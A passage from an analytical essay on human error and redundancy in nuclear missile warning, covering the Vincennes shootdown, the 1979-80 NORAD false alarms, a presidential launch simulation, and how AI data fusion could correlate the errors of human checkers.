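The crew had good reason to expect an attack. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. After that missed threat, the Navy lowered its threshold for firing, revising its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait until someone shot at them. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a military and civilian airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July.

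In the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the captain fights, the mistake developed in stages:

1. The airliner appeared 27 minutes after any scheduled departure, and the crew labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile".
2. The officer in charge of identification used a console that sends a radio query to an aircraft's transponder and shows the reply. At least once it showed a military code, Mode II, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code. He had set the console to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it moved, so he may have picked up another aircraft on or near the airfield.
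3. He announced that the contact was an F-14, and the crew changed its label. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputed the F-14 identification.
4. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the officer relaying tactical information reported that it was losing altitude. It was actually climbing. Three others on watch also believed that it was descending.
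5. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

The ship's data tapes, as the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes them, show an ordinary flight:

| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A continuous signal in the mode civilian aircraft use | A military signal |
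| Altitude | Climbing steadily | Descending, just before firing |
| Type of aircraft | No identification | F-14 |

The error spread because people heard one another's conclusions before they had checked the evidence. After the announcement, everyone saw the aircraft labelled as a fighter on the display, and a fighter on an attack run might well descend. Crowe could not tell whether the three other people who reported a descent had reached that conclusion independently. If four people each had a 10 per cent chance of misreading the altitude, the chance that all four would independently misread it is 1 in 10,000, but if three of them repeated what the first had said, the chance that all four would be wrong is 1 in 10.

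The display did not help either. Crowe wanted the Navy to look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen that the captain and his senior officers used. He also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. During the battle the ship heeled over sharply in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots, and Rogers was also responsible for two other warships. He had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and had to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles.

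The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Task fixation and distortion of data match two of the laboratory effects, narrowed attention and reading data to fit the expected threat. Fogarty was right to say only "may", because the transponder console could also have misled a calm crew, and the investigators could not satisfactorily explain why the tactical officer thought the aircraft was descending.

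Crowe went further and argued that the mistakes probably did not change the outcome. Even without the F-14 label, he wrote, the captain would have faced an unidentified aircraft heading for his ship and ignoring his warnings. But an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai could also have headed towards the ship, given off no military radar signals and missed warnings on the distress frequencies. Most of the evidence Crowe listed fitted an airliner nearly as well as a fighter. Only the reported transponder code and descent pointed strongly to an attack, and both reports were wrong.

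Some invented figures show how much those two observations could matter. Suppose the other evidence made it 10 per cent likely that the aircraft was hostile, or odds of 1 to 9. If a fighter was ten times as likely as an airliner to produce the military code, and five times as likely to be descending, the odds become

(1 ÷ 9) × 10 × 5 = 5.6 to 1

or about 85 per cent. If Crowe is right that Rogers would have fired anyway, then on these figures he would have fired at an aircraft that was 90 per cent likely to be harmless. Crowe's argument clears the crew's mistakes of blame only by implying that the captain's threshold was extremely low.

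Crowe was also not a neutral reviewer. He had given the public the first official account of the shootdown, in which the aircraft was diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 mph.

### Did the crew overrule a correct machine?

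The official account does not support Kahn and colleagues' description of the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the aircraft accurately, but Crowe points out that it "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft. People had to do that, so the crew had no correct identification from the system to reject.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Before the investigation was published, The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the radar had worked and its operators had misinterpreted their screens. The altitude data showed the jet climbing, but people in the room reported that it was descending. Anyone who had read the data carefully and believed it would have had a reason to hold fire.

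The F-14 label came about in the opposite way. The officer trusted a reading on his console too readily, which is closer to automation bias. In the same few minutes the crew accepted a misleading reading and contradicted an accurate one, and both errors favoured the threat they expected. Summing up the disaster as either too much or too little trust in the machine is therefore misleading.

The case matters for nuclear warning because people often describe the human safeguard as the power to overrule a computer. Petrov and the Vincennes crew both reached conclusions that conflicted with their equipment. Petrov doubted that there was an attack because of how his system worked, whereas the Vincennes crew believed that there was one, and departing from the altitude data made them more certain. The officer aboard who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial came closest to operator scepticism,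 but he was doubting his colleagues' conclusion, not necessarily the equipment.

According to the Iran Chamber Society, the crew of another warship, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. So the available evidence did not force the conclusion that the aircraft was a threat, but the correct judgement on the Sides did not save the airliner.

### Fifteen minutes as president

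If operators pass on a false alarm, the national leader is the last person who can doubt it. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation of that moment. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. They ran it with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

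Borger (2021), in *15 minutes to save the world*, describes taking part. A siren sends the president to an underground situation room while the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. An officer there has high confidence that 299 Russian missiles are on their way and says they will kill about two million Americans. A general says the president must decide before a clock reaches zero or lose all the land-based missiles. The president has three strike plans, of which the smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the largest 30 to 45 million.

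Borger struggled to follow the briefing over the siren and took a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn it off. He asked whether a cyberattack might have caused the warning, and his aides could not rule it out. He rejected all three plans and ordered retaliation only after the first warheads had landed and proved the attack real. Then he froze until time ran out. Weiner told Scientific American that people in such situations forget what they have told themselves to remember.

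The study is sometimes said to have found that 90 per cent of its 79 participants (about 71 people) chose to strike. That figure has no clear source in Weiner and Kütt's own work. It does not appear on the project's web page or in the description of the data they deposited in April 2025 (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*). The deposit contains transcripts of what participants did and of interviews with them afterwards, and its listing gave 1 December 2025 as the release date. Annelise Riles writes in her newsletter, Everyday Ambassador, that two thirds of participants (about 53 people) chose to launch.

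The figures may refer to different groups, because Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two separate sets of observations, according to an abstract published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They may also count different things. Borger ordered a strike but made it conditional on nuclear explosions, and an analyst could reasonably count that as retaliation or as restraint. It is safer to rely on what Kütt told Borger in 2021, that most people had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. In February 2026, Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* still listed a related paper by Weiner, Kütt and three colleagues as a manuscript.

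Even a reliable percentage would not show how often stress leads to a wrong decision. An attack with 299 missiles is much more plausible than one with the five that Petrov saw, and someone who believes in deterrence may think that retaliation is right. Participants also knew that nobody would die. They had three strike plans and a general pressing them to choose, so the way the options were presented may have influenced them as much as the time limit did. To isolate the effect of stress, researchers would have to give the same information to a comparison group with hours to decide. Weiner did report that some people seemed to choose an option just to end the experience, which suggests that pressure affected their decisions.

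The study tests leaders' choices. Officials told participants that an attack was very probably happening, and the participants had to decide what to do. Warning officers have to assess whether an attack is happening at all, so the result cannot be used as an error rate for someone like Petrov. It is relevant to what happens after such an officer fails. If leaders would nearly always act on a high-confidence warning, a state that launches on warning has very little protection above the level of its operators.

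### What training and experience can preserve

Practice reduces the harm that stress does. In a 1996 review of 37 studies, Teri Saunders and colleagues found that people who had trained for stressful situations were less anxious and performed better in them. The usual method is to explain how stress affects people, teach ways of coping, and then rehearse under gradually increasing pressure. Much of that research dealt with ordinary fears such as examinations and public speaking, so it is better evidence for the general principle than for how well such training would work in a warning centre.

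The reactor tables include a similar benefit from experience. THERP multiplies the error rate for carrying out actions by up to 5 for skilled operators under severe stress, and by up to 10 for novices. In SPAR-H, a lot of experience halves the error rate for diagnosis, which would lower the earlier calculation from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. These figures are assumptions, and Boring and Blackman say that the credit for good conditions came from expert judgement, with no direct link to data.

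The content of training matters as much as its frequency. The Vincennes crew had trained as a team and had fresh briefings on the threat, and Crowe thought it reasonable and necessary for Rogers to rely on their reports. That preparation helped them to act quickly together, but it also made an attack the obvious explanation for an unidentified aircraft. After the disaster, the US Navy funded a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed training for this problem. One of its methods taught officers to build a story that explained all the evidence, look for what did not fit, and consider another explanation if there was time.

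Warning officers can rehearse that way in a simulator, but leaders rarely rehearse at all. Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill of the launch decision, Borger reports. Other presidents sometimes discussed the options with aides around a table, but more often sent someone in their place.

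## Adding more people and more sensors

Any one officer may misjudge an alarm because of fear, poor training or too much trust in the computer. Engineers deal with unreliable parts through redundancy, which means that something else does or checks the same job. The American warning system is highly redundant, and this redundancy exposed two of the worst false alarms on record, in 1979 and 1980. But an extra check is useful only if it can be right when the first one is wrong.

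### What each check guards against

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the codes and keys for launching one. A second person must be present who is trained to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In the underground centres that control America's Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against one person's treachery, breakdown or mistake. It protects very little against a false warning, because both officers act on the same order and neither has seen any evidence of an attack.

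Minuteman crews also check one another. Five launch centres share each squadron of 50 missiles, and a prompt launch takes "votes" from two of them. If one crew turns its keys alone, its vote at most starts a timer, and the other centres can cancel it. A rogue crew therefore can't start a war by itself. A mistaken order is harder to stop, since it reaches all five crews at once and only two need to obey. Suppose each crew had an even chance of refusing a doubtful order, which is far more defiance than anyone expects. Of the 32 equally likely combinations of obeying and refusing, only six have fewer than two crews obeying:

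6 ÷ 32 = 19 per cent

The missiles would still launch 81 per cent of the time. A low threshold favours the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, because the squadron can launch even after an attack has destroyed most of its centres.

Dual phenomenology means requiring two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated that year's false alarms, call it a "fundamental and critical design feature" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Sunlight on a cloud, which probably misled Petrov's satellite, gives no radar echo, and falling space debris can fool a radar but has no burning engine for a satellite to detect. However, radar confirmation comes late, as in Petrov's case.

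Assessment conferences add people. In 1980 four command posts took part: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC, the forerunner of STRATCOM), the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels:

1. In a missile display conference, duty officers compare what they see.
2. A threat assessment conference brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions to help forces survive.
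3. A missile attack conference brings in the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 conferences to evaluate a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate a threat, or about 12 conferences a day. Over those 18 months only four events reached a threat assessment conference. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers kept the alarm below that level.

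Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who decide whether the country is under attack to be separate from those who decide how to respond, and found nobody in the military who disagreed. That separation has since weakened. According to Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, STRATCOM always briefs the president on nuclear options and has also become more central to assessing an attack and notifying the president. Its commander might ring the president's mobile phone before the formal conference begins.

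A US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that two officials should have to certify any order for first use before the military carried it out. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. This would guard against an impulsive or unlawful order, but it would do little about a false alarm. A president who believes a false alarm thinks the other side has already fired, so would not see the order as first use. Even if the rule applied, neither official would be vouching for the evidence of an attack. To cover false alarms, someone would have to vouch for the warning within the few minutes the president has to decide.

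### November 1979: every screen agreed

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed the same huge Soviet attack at the same time. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) gives a less clear explanation, that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack and the simulation somehow got into the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

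Several command posts were watching the output of the same computer system, so their agreement added no evidence. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or shared belief defeats several safeguards at once. The pattern on the screens was also deliberately realistic.

That fault did not affect the sensors. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the early-warning radars within minutes, and neither showed any sign of an attack. Low tension with Moscow also made people sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD's staff later told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

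They still needed time to establish it. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD reached its conclusion eight minutes after the missiles appeared. By that point in Blair's timetable, the president may already be on the phone. While NORAD was still checking, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard.

NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate computer, but there had been no money for one. Afterwards the government spent $16 million on a test facility away from the operational machines.

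### June 1980: every screen disagreed

The alarms of June 1980 came from a safety check. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route, so they stayed clear, and staff could not see what they were sending out.

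The main alarm came on 3 June. The sequence below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the memo in which Harold Brown explained it to President Carter:

1. At about 2.26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. SAC rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.
2. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard.
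3. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
4. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Soon the display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.
5. The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
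6. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and SAC's alert a minute later.

Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons why the data was disbelieved within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The third reason depended on luck, because a fault could have sent the same plausible number to every post. That would have removed the second and third reasons, as happened in November, and left only the lack of sensor detections as a reason for doubt.

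SAC could have made the decisive comparison itself, because it received data directly from the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars as well as NORAD's processed version. But its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and was not required to compare the two first. The instructions changed only after June, so that under most conditions the officer would make the comparison before alerting the bombers.

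Adding people prolonged the incident. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post already thought the data were wrong when the Pentagon officer convened the senior conference "as a way of terminating the incident". NORAD had judged the warning false nine minutes earlier, according to its own chronology. Convening the conference triggered routine precautions, and Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

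In an often-repeated story, the warning got much further. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the call better. Gates was retelling someone else's account from memory, and the story is hard to reconcile with staff having disbelieved the data within minutes.

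Official assessments also differ. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the errors correctly. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting bomber engines is a long way from launching missiles. In a tense week, however, the Soviet Union might have seen the bombers preparing and reacted.

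### When more sensors would not help

The other two threat assessment conferences were about real objects. On 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call, which would have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Meanwhile NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". Comparing the radars worked, but partly because the officer departed from the procedure.

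On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the possible paths of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Redundant sensors protect against sensor faults, but the question that night was where a real missile was going. Additional satellites and radars would simply have confirmed that there had been a launch. Russia faced the same difficulty with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995.

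### The arithmetic of a second checker

The mixed pool of operators described earlier passed on 16 per cent of false alarms as genuine. If two operators from that pool check every alarm and their failures are independent, both will fail only

0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026

or 2.6 per cent of the time. Three would fail together 0.4 per cent of the time. On these numbers, a state could make its warning system almost as safe as it liked by adding more people.

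Now suppose that 30 per cent of failures have a common cause, such as a convincing fault that appears on everybody's screen. When it strikes, all the checkers fail together. That happens for 0.30 × 0.16 = 0.048 of false alarms, and each checker fails separately on a further 0.112:

two checkers: 0.048 + 0.112² ≈ 0.06

three checkers: 0.048 + 0.112³ ≈ 0.05

The second checker cuts the failure rate from 16 to 6 per cent. The third cuts it only to 5, and ten would still fail together 4.8 per cent of the time. Reducing the failures that checkers share would help more. If only 10 per cent of failures were shared, two checkers would fail together 3.7 per cent of the time, less often than three checkers who share 30 per cent of theirs.

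Requiring two checkers to agree increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each independently relays 95 per cent of real warnings, both will relay only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, so the miss rate nearly doubles from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

| Who must accept the warning | False alarm passes (independent failures) | False alarm passes (30% shared) | Real warning passes (independent misses) |
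|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 16% | 16% | 95% |
| Both of two | 2.6% | 6% | 90% |
| All of three | 0.4% | 5% | 86% |
| Any two of three | 7% | 8% | 99% |

Requiring two of three to agree is the only rule in the table that does better than a single checker in both respects. It needs three people or systems that judge independently, and it stops fewer false alarms than a rule that gives each of them a veto.

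The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, and there is no public data to measure it. It would certainly change with circumstances. In a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous, every officer in the room has read the same intelligence and fears the same attack, so a shared belief could account for most failures and a second opinion would then be least useful.

In practice, misses might also be worse than the table suggests, because an attacker can cause them. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in a war. A rigid rule that radar must confirm satellite warnings would then block a genuine one. They also asked whether the officers who handled the stray data so well could have coped with a real attack straight after it. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not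 lead people to ignore a real one.

### Sagan's objections

Scott Sagan has made the most thorough case against relying on redundancy, in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* and in later articles. His first argument is that a common cause can make several safeguards fail at once. He describes an alarm on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have checked the report were not operating, and the office that normally warned of passing satellites had been busy with crisis work. NORAD could be sure the report was false only when nothing exploded near Tampa.

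Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. In the 1960s SAC kept a B-52 bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so the crew could see whether the base was still there if contact with the radar failed. In January 1968 the B-52 on that duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had exploded, the United States could have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, as in a real attack. NORAD's constant test messages of 1980 were a smaller example of a safeguard causing an accident.

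Sagan's second objection is that responsibility spreads out. People make less effort to check something when they know that others are checking it too. In a well-known experiment from 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before it ended. Among those who thought four others were listening, 31 per cent did. If five such people acted separately, the chance that at least one would report it is

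1 − 0.69⁵ = 84 per cent

which is no better than one person alone. Later research found the effect to be weaker in obviously dangerous emergencies, and a duty officer has a job to do, unlike a bystander. But on 3 June 1980 everyone on the line thought the alarm was false, and it still took half an hour to end it. When Carter took part in a missile-attack drill, an adviser recalled to the National Security Archive, there were more than 20 people on the call and he had no idea who most of them were. It is easy to imagine each of them assuming that another had checked the radars.

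The third objection is that extra safeguards can encourage people to take more risks, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's quick alert partly by arguing that many more steps, all under senior control, stood between starting engines and attacking. That is a fair defence of one reversible precaution, but if everyone in the chain reasons that way, each of them will pass on more doubtful warnings than they would as the last check. Similarly, a government can feel safe with launch on warning because it has two sets of sensors. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, said he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

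Sagan adds that officials learn too little from such events because they blame a chip or a clumsy technician rather than the system that let one small fault reach every command post.

### The reply from high-reliability research

From the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that redundancy could work well if people used it actively. Several people watch every landing on a carrier, and even the most junior sailor on deck may stop one. The group also found that such organisations reward people who admit mistakes, whereas Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his logbook. In one often-told case, a seaman on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on deck, which could have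 wrecked an engine. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere, and the next day his commander praised him in front of the crew.

La Porte later complained that Sagan had attacked a straw man. The Berkeley group had described what unusually reliable organisations do and never promised that copying them would prevent every accident.

American missile warning fits their description in some respects. Officers at the four command posts held about 12 conferences a day in early 1980, which gave them constant practice in comparing evidence and rejecting alarms. NORAD began an investigation on 28 May, before the serious alarms, after a six-second false display. No fighters took off in June, so the command had learned something from the November alarm.

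The evidence favours Sagan on one important point, NORAD's handling of computer faults. All 3,703 routine conferences came from real physical signals or from changes to the sensors. False data from computer faults were a separate problem. NORAD believed that they occurred two or three times a year, but kept no records of them until June 1980. That would have fallen short of the Berkeley researchers' standards, as would a carrier that recorded every bad landing but no failures of its landing instruments. After the fault on 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch a repeat, but it failed to identify the next one in time three days later.

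Carrier crews also have the advantage of finding out quickly who was right. Warning crews can learn every day how to dismiss harmless launches, but no crew has ever had a nuclear attack to confirm.

Chatham House draws a more modest lesson from Petrov, whose scientific background set him apart from his colleagues. It recommends involving people with complementary expertise, though it admits that differing views could be an impediment when there are only minutes to decide. By the arithmetic above, a physicist and a pilot give more protection against error than two pilots if the physicist and the pilot tend to make different mistakes.

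### One AI system behind every checker

People could make the comparisons that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 because they could check the separate sensors as well as the processed display. AI could make that harder. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT who once worked for the Joint Staff, suggests that AI could combine infrared and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence on an enemy's readiness. He expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest because the assessment is already partly automated.

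Long may be right about how often such a system would raise a false alarm, but that doesn't settle whether anyone would catch one. If the system gives NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon a single figure, such as a 90 per cent chance of attack, all three are checking the same judgement. An officer may not be able to tell whether the satellites and the radars agree or whether a strong signal from one has outweighed the lack of one from the other. The sensors are physically different, but the system combines their data into one interpretation, which can be wrong about both.

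Suppose such a system raises the shared part of the failures from 30 to 80 per cent. Two checkers would then fail together

0.128 + 0.032² ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for one. Nearly all the benefit of the second person has gone, though the number of people in the room is the same and officials can still truthfully say that humans check every warning.

Giving the AI intelligence reports as well as sensor data creates another problem, because the officers have usually read the same reports and may count them twice. Suppose the AI puts the probability of an attack at 50 per cent after allowing for reports that raised the odds tenfold. An officer who thinks that figure is based on sensors alone, and allows for the reports again, would arrive at 91 per cent.

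Participants in the Federation's roundtable in February 2026 wanted redundant systems wherever AI might add to nuclear risk. A second system would need different builders, different training data and, ideally, a different sensor to be independent of the first. Neither system should receive the other's output before producing its own, and the officer should see both outputs along with the raw data.

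Even then the errors would probably be correlated. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification, for a simple imaginary missile-defence system. Over a million trials, several programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard cases. Language models show a similar pattern. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of them in 2025 and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A missile-warning system would be a different kind of model, but rival versions would all be trained without recordings of a real nuclear attack, because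 none exist.

Building systems separately can still keep a fault in one from affecting the others. If this brought the shared part of their failures back down from 80 to 30 per cent, two checkers would fail together 6 per cent of the time instead of 13. After the second alarm of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The faulty chip could no longer affect the warnings, but the backup could not produce some of the displays that staff used to assess an attack in detail.

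## Procedures and rules for using machine advice

A second sensor helps only if somebody checks it. After the false alarms of June 1980, SAC's duty officers generally had to compare the display with the satellites' own data before alerting the bombers. A careful officer might have done this anyway, but the requirement also applied to careless ones.

No sceptical individual can provide that consistency, because someone else takes over at the end of the shift. In the invented pool of operators described earlier, the weaker fifth passed on 60 per cent of false alarms as genuine. If a procedure cut that to 10 per cent and left the other operators' rate unchanged, the average for the pool would fall from 16 to 6 per cent. The chance of stopping ten false alarms in a row would rise from 17 to 54 per cent.

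### Reactor procedures after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power companies rewrote their emergency procedures after an accident in which a crew misread their instruments. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

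Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the crew cut back the flow. A gauge showed the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, and their training had warned them not to let it fill up. A rising level normally means there is plenty of water, but this time the leak was at the top of the tank, and the level rose while the reactor ran short. About half the core melted. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running.

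Under the procedures of the time, a crew had to diagnose what had gone wrong, such as a broken pipe or a burst tube, and then open the instructions for that event. If they guessed wrong, they followed the wrong instructions. The NRC made the companies write new procedures that start from symptoms, which a crew can read off the instruments without knowing the cause. Plants built by Westinghouse, for example, adopted a list of six "critical safety functions", including whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether water is cooling the core. The crew checks them in a fixed order and restores whichever is failing. The new rules also forbid a crew to cut back the emergency pumps until the cooling water is safely below boiling point, whatever the pressuriser gauge shows.

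The NRC also required each shift to have a technical adviser, an engineer who does not work the controls and can check the crew's reading of the situation. Some designers have stopped relying on the crew early in an accident. German safety rules require automatic systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without human help. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours. This fits the THERP tables, which give a crew no chance of diagnosing a fault in the first minute.

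Even with good procedures, crews can struggle when the symptoms are misleading. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, had to find and isolate a burst tube in a steam generator. Thirteen did so within the target time when the usual signs were present, but only seven did when an additional fault hid the radiation that normally reveals such a leak.

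A symptom-based procedure for missile warning would replace "Is this an attack?" with questions that have plain answers:

1. Is anyone running a test or an exercise?
2. Does the raw sensor picture show a rocket plume?
3. Do the other command posts see the same numbers?
4. Has a different kind of sensor had time to detect the missiles, and if so, has it?

The first question would have helped in January 1978 and November 1979. The second pointed to the right conclusion in 1983, and the third did so in June 1980. The fourth would have stopped Petrov from treating the lack of radar confirmation as evidence before the radars could have seen anything. The list has to be short because an American warning team has about three minutes. Pilots and reactor crews deal with the same problem by memorising the first few steps of an emergency procedure.

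The comparison with reactors fails in two ways. When a reactor malfunctions, shutting it down is nearly always safe, so engineers can automate the shutdown and give the crew time to think. A state that plans to launch on warning has no equally safe automatic response, because both launching and waiting could be disastrous. Reactor faults also aren't designed to deceive the crew, whereas an attacker might blind a sensor so that the answer to the fourth question is no.

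### When to show the machine's answer

A procedure can control when an officer sees a software recommendation. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, 199 people got advice from a simulated AI about changing the ingredients of meals. Those who had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it immediately with an explanation. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best, so officers at a warning centre might choose a less protective display if they were allowed to pick their own.

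Writing down the first estimate also helps the next person in the chain. In the earlier example, an officer who would have put the chance of attack at 10 per cent raises it to 50 after seeing the machine's estimate of 90. A commander who receives only the 50 cannot tell that the officer's own reading of the data suggested an attack was unlikely. If the procedure requires both of the officer's estimates, the commander can see how much the machine's estimate changed the officer's. Recording both takes a few seconds, but it works only if the officer can look at the raw data before the software has interpreted it.

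The results from Kahn and colleagues' cadets and from the participants placed in Petrov's situation suggest that training, including practice with an AI that fails, may also help. But training wears off, whereas a form would require operators to give two numbers on every shift.

### How the list of options changes the choice

The people who write a procedure also decide which options its users see, such as the confidence levels a warning team can report or the strike plans a president can choose. Several experiments have tested how much these lists of options affect decisions.

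In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States was going to win, but most participants were told how many American troops would die if the ground war continued, with figures ranging from 100 to 40,000. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. Half the participants chose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. For the other half, the strike would kill 2 million. Later, everyone chose again from all three options, the ground war and the two strikes.

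| | First offered the smaller strike | First offered the larger strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a strike in the first round | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Chose the smaller strike in the second round | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Chose the larger strike in the second round | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Chose either strike in the second round | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, published before the study, describes the result as a decoy effect, the trick cinemas use when they price a medium popcorn to make the large one look like a bargain. The published figures do not support that description. When people were offered the larger strike as well as the smaller one, support for the smaller one fell slightly. Of the people who had chosen the smaller strike, 11.6 per cent moved to the larger one and 9.3 per cent went back to the ground war, some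 of them apparently shocked to see the two death tolls side by side.

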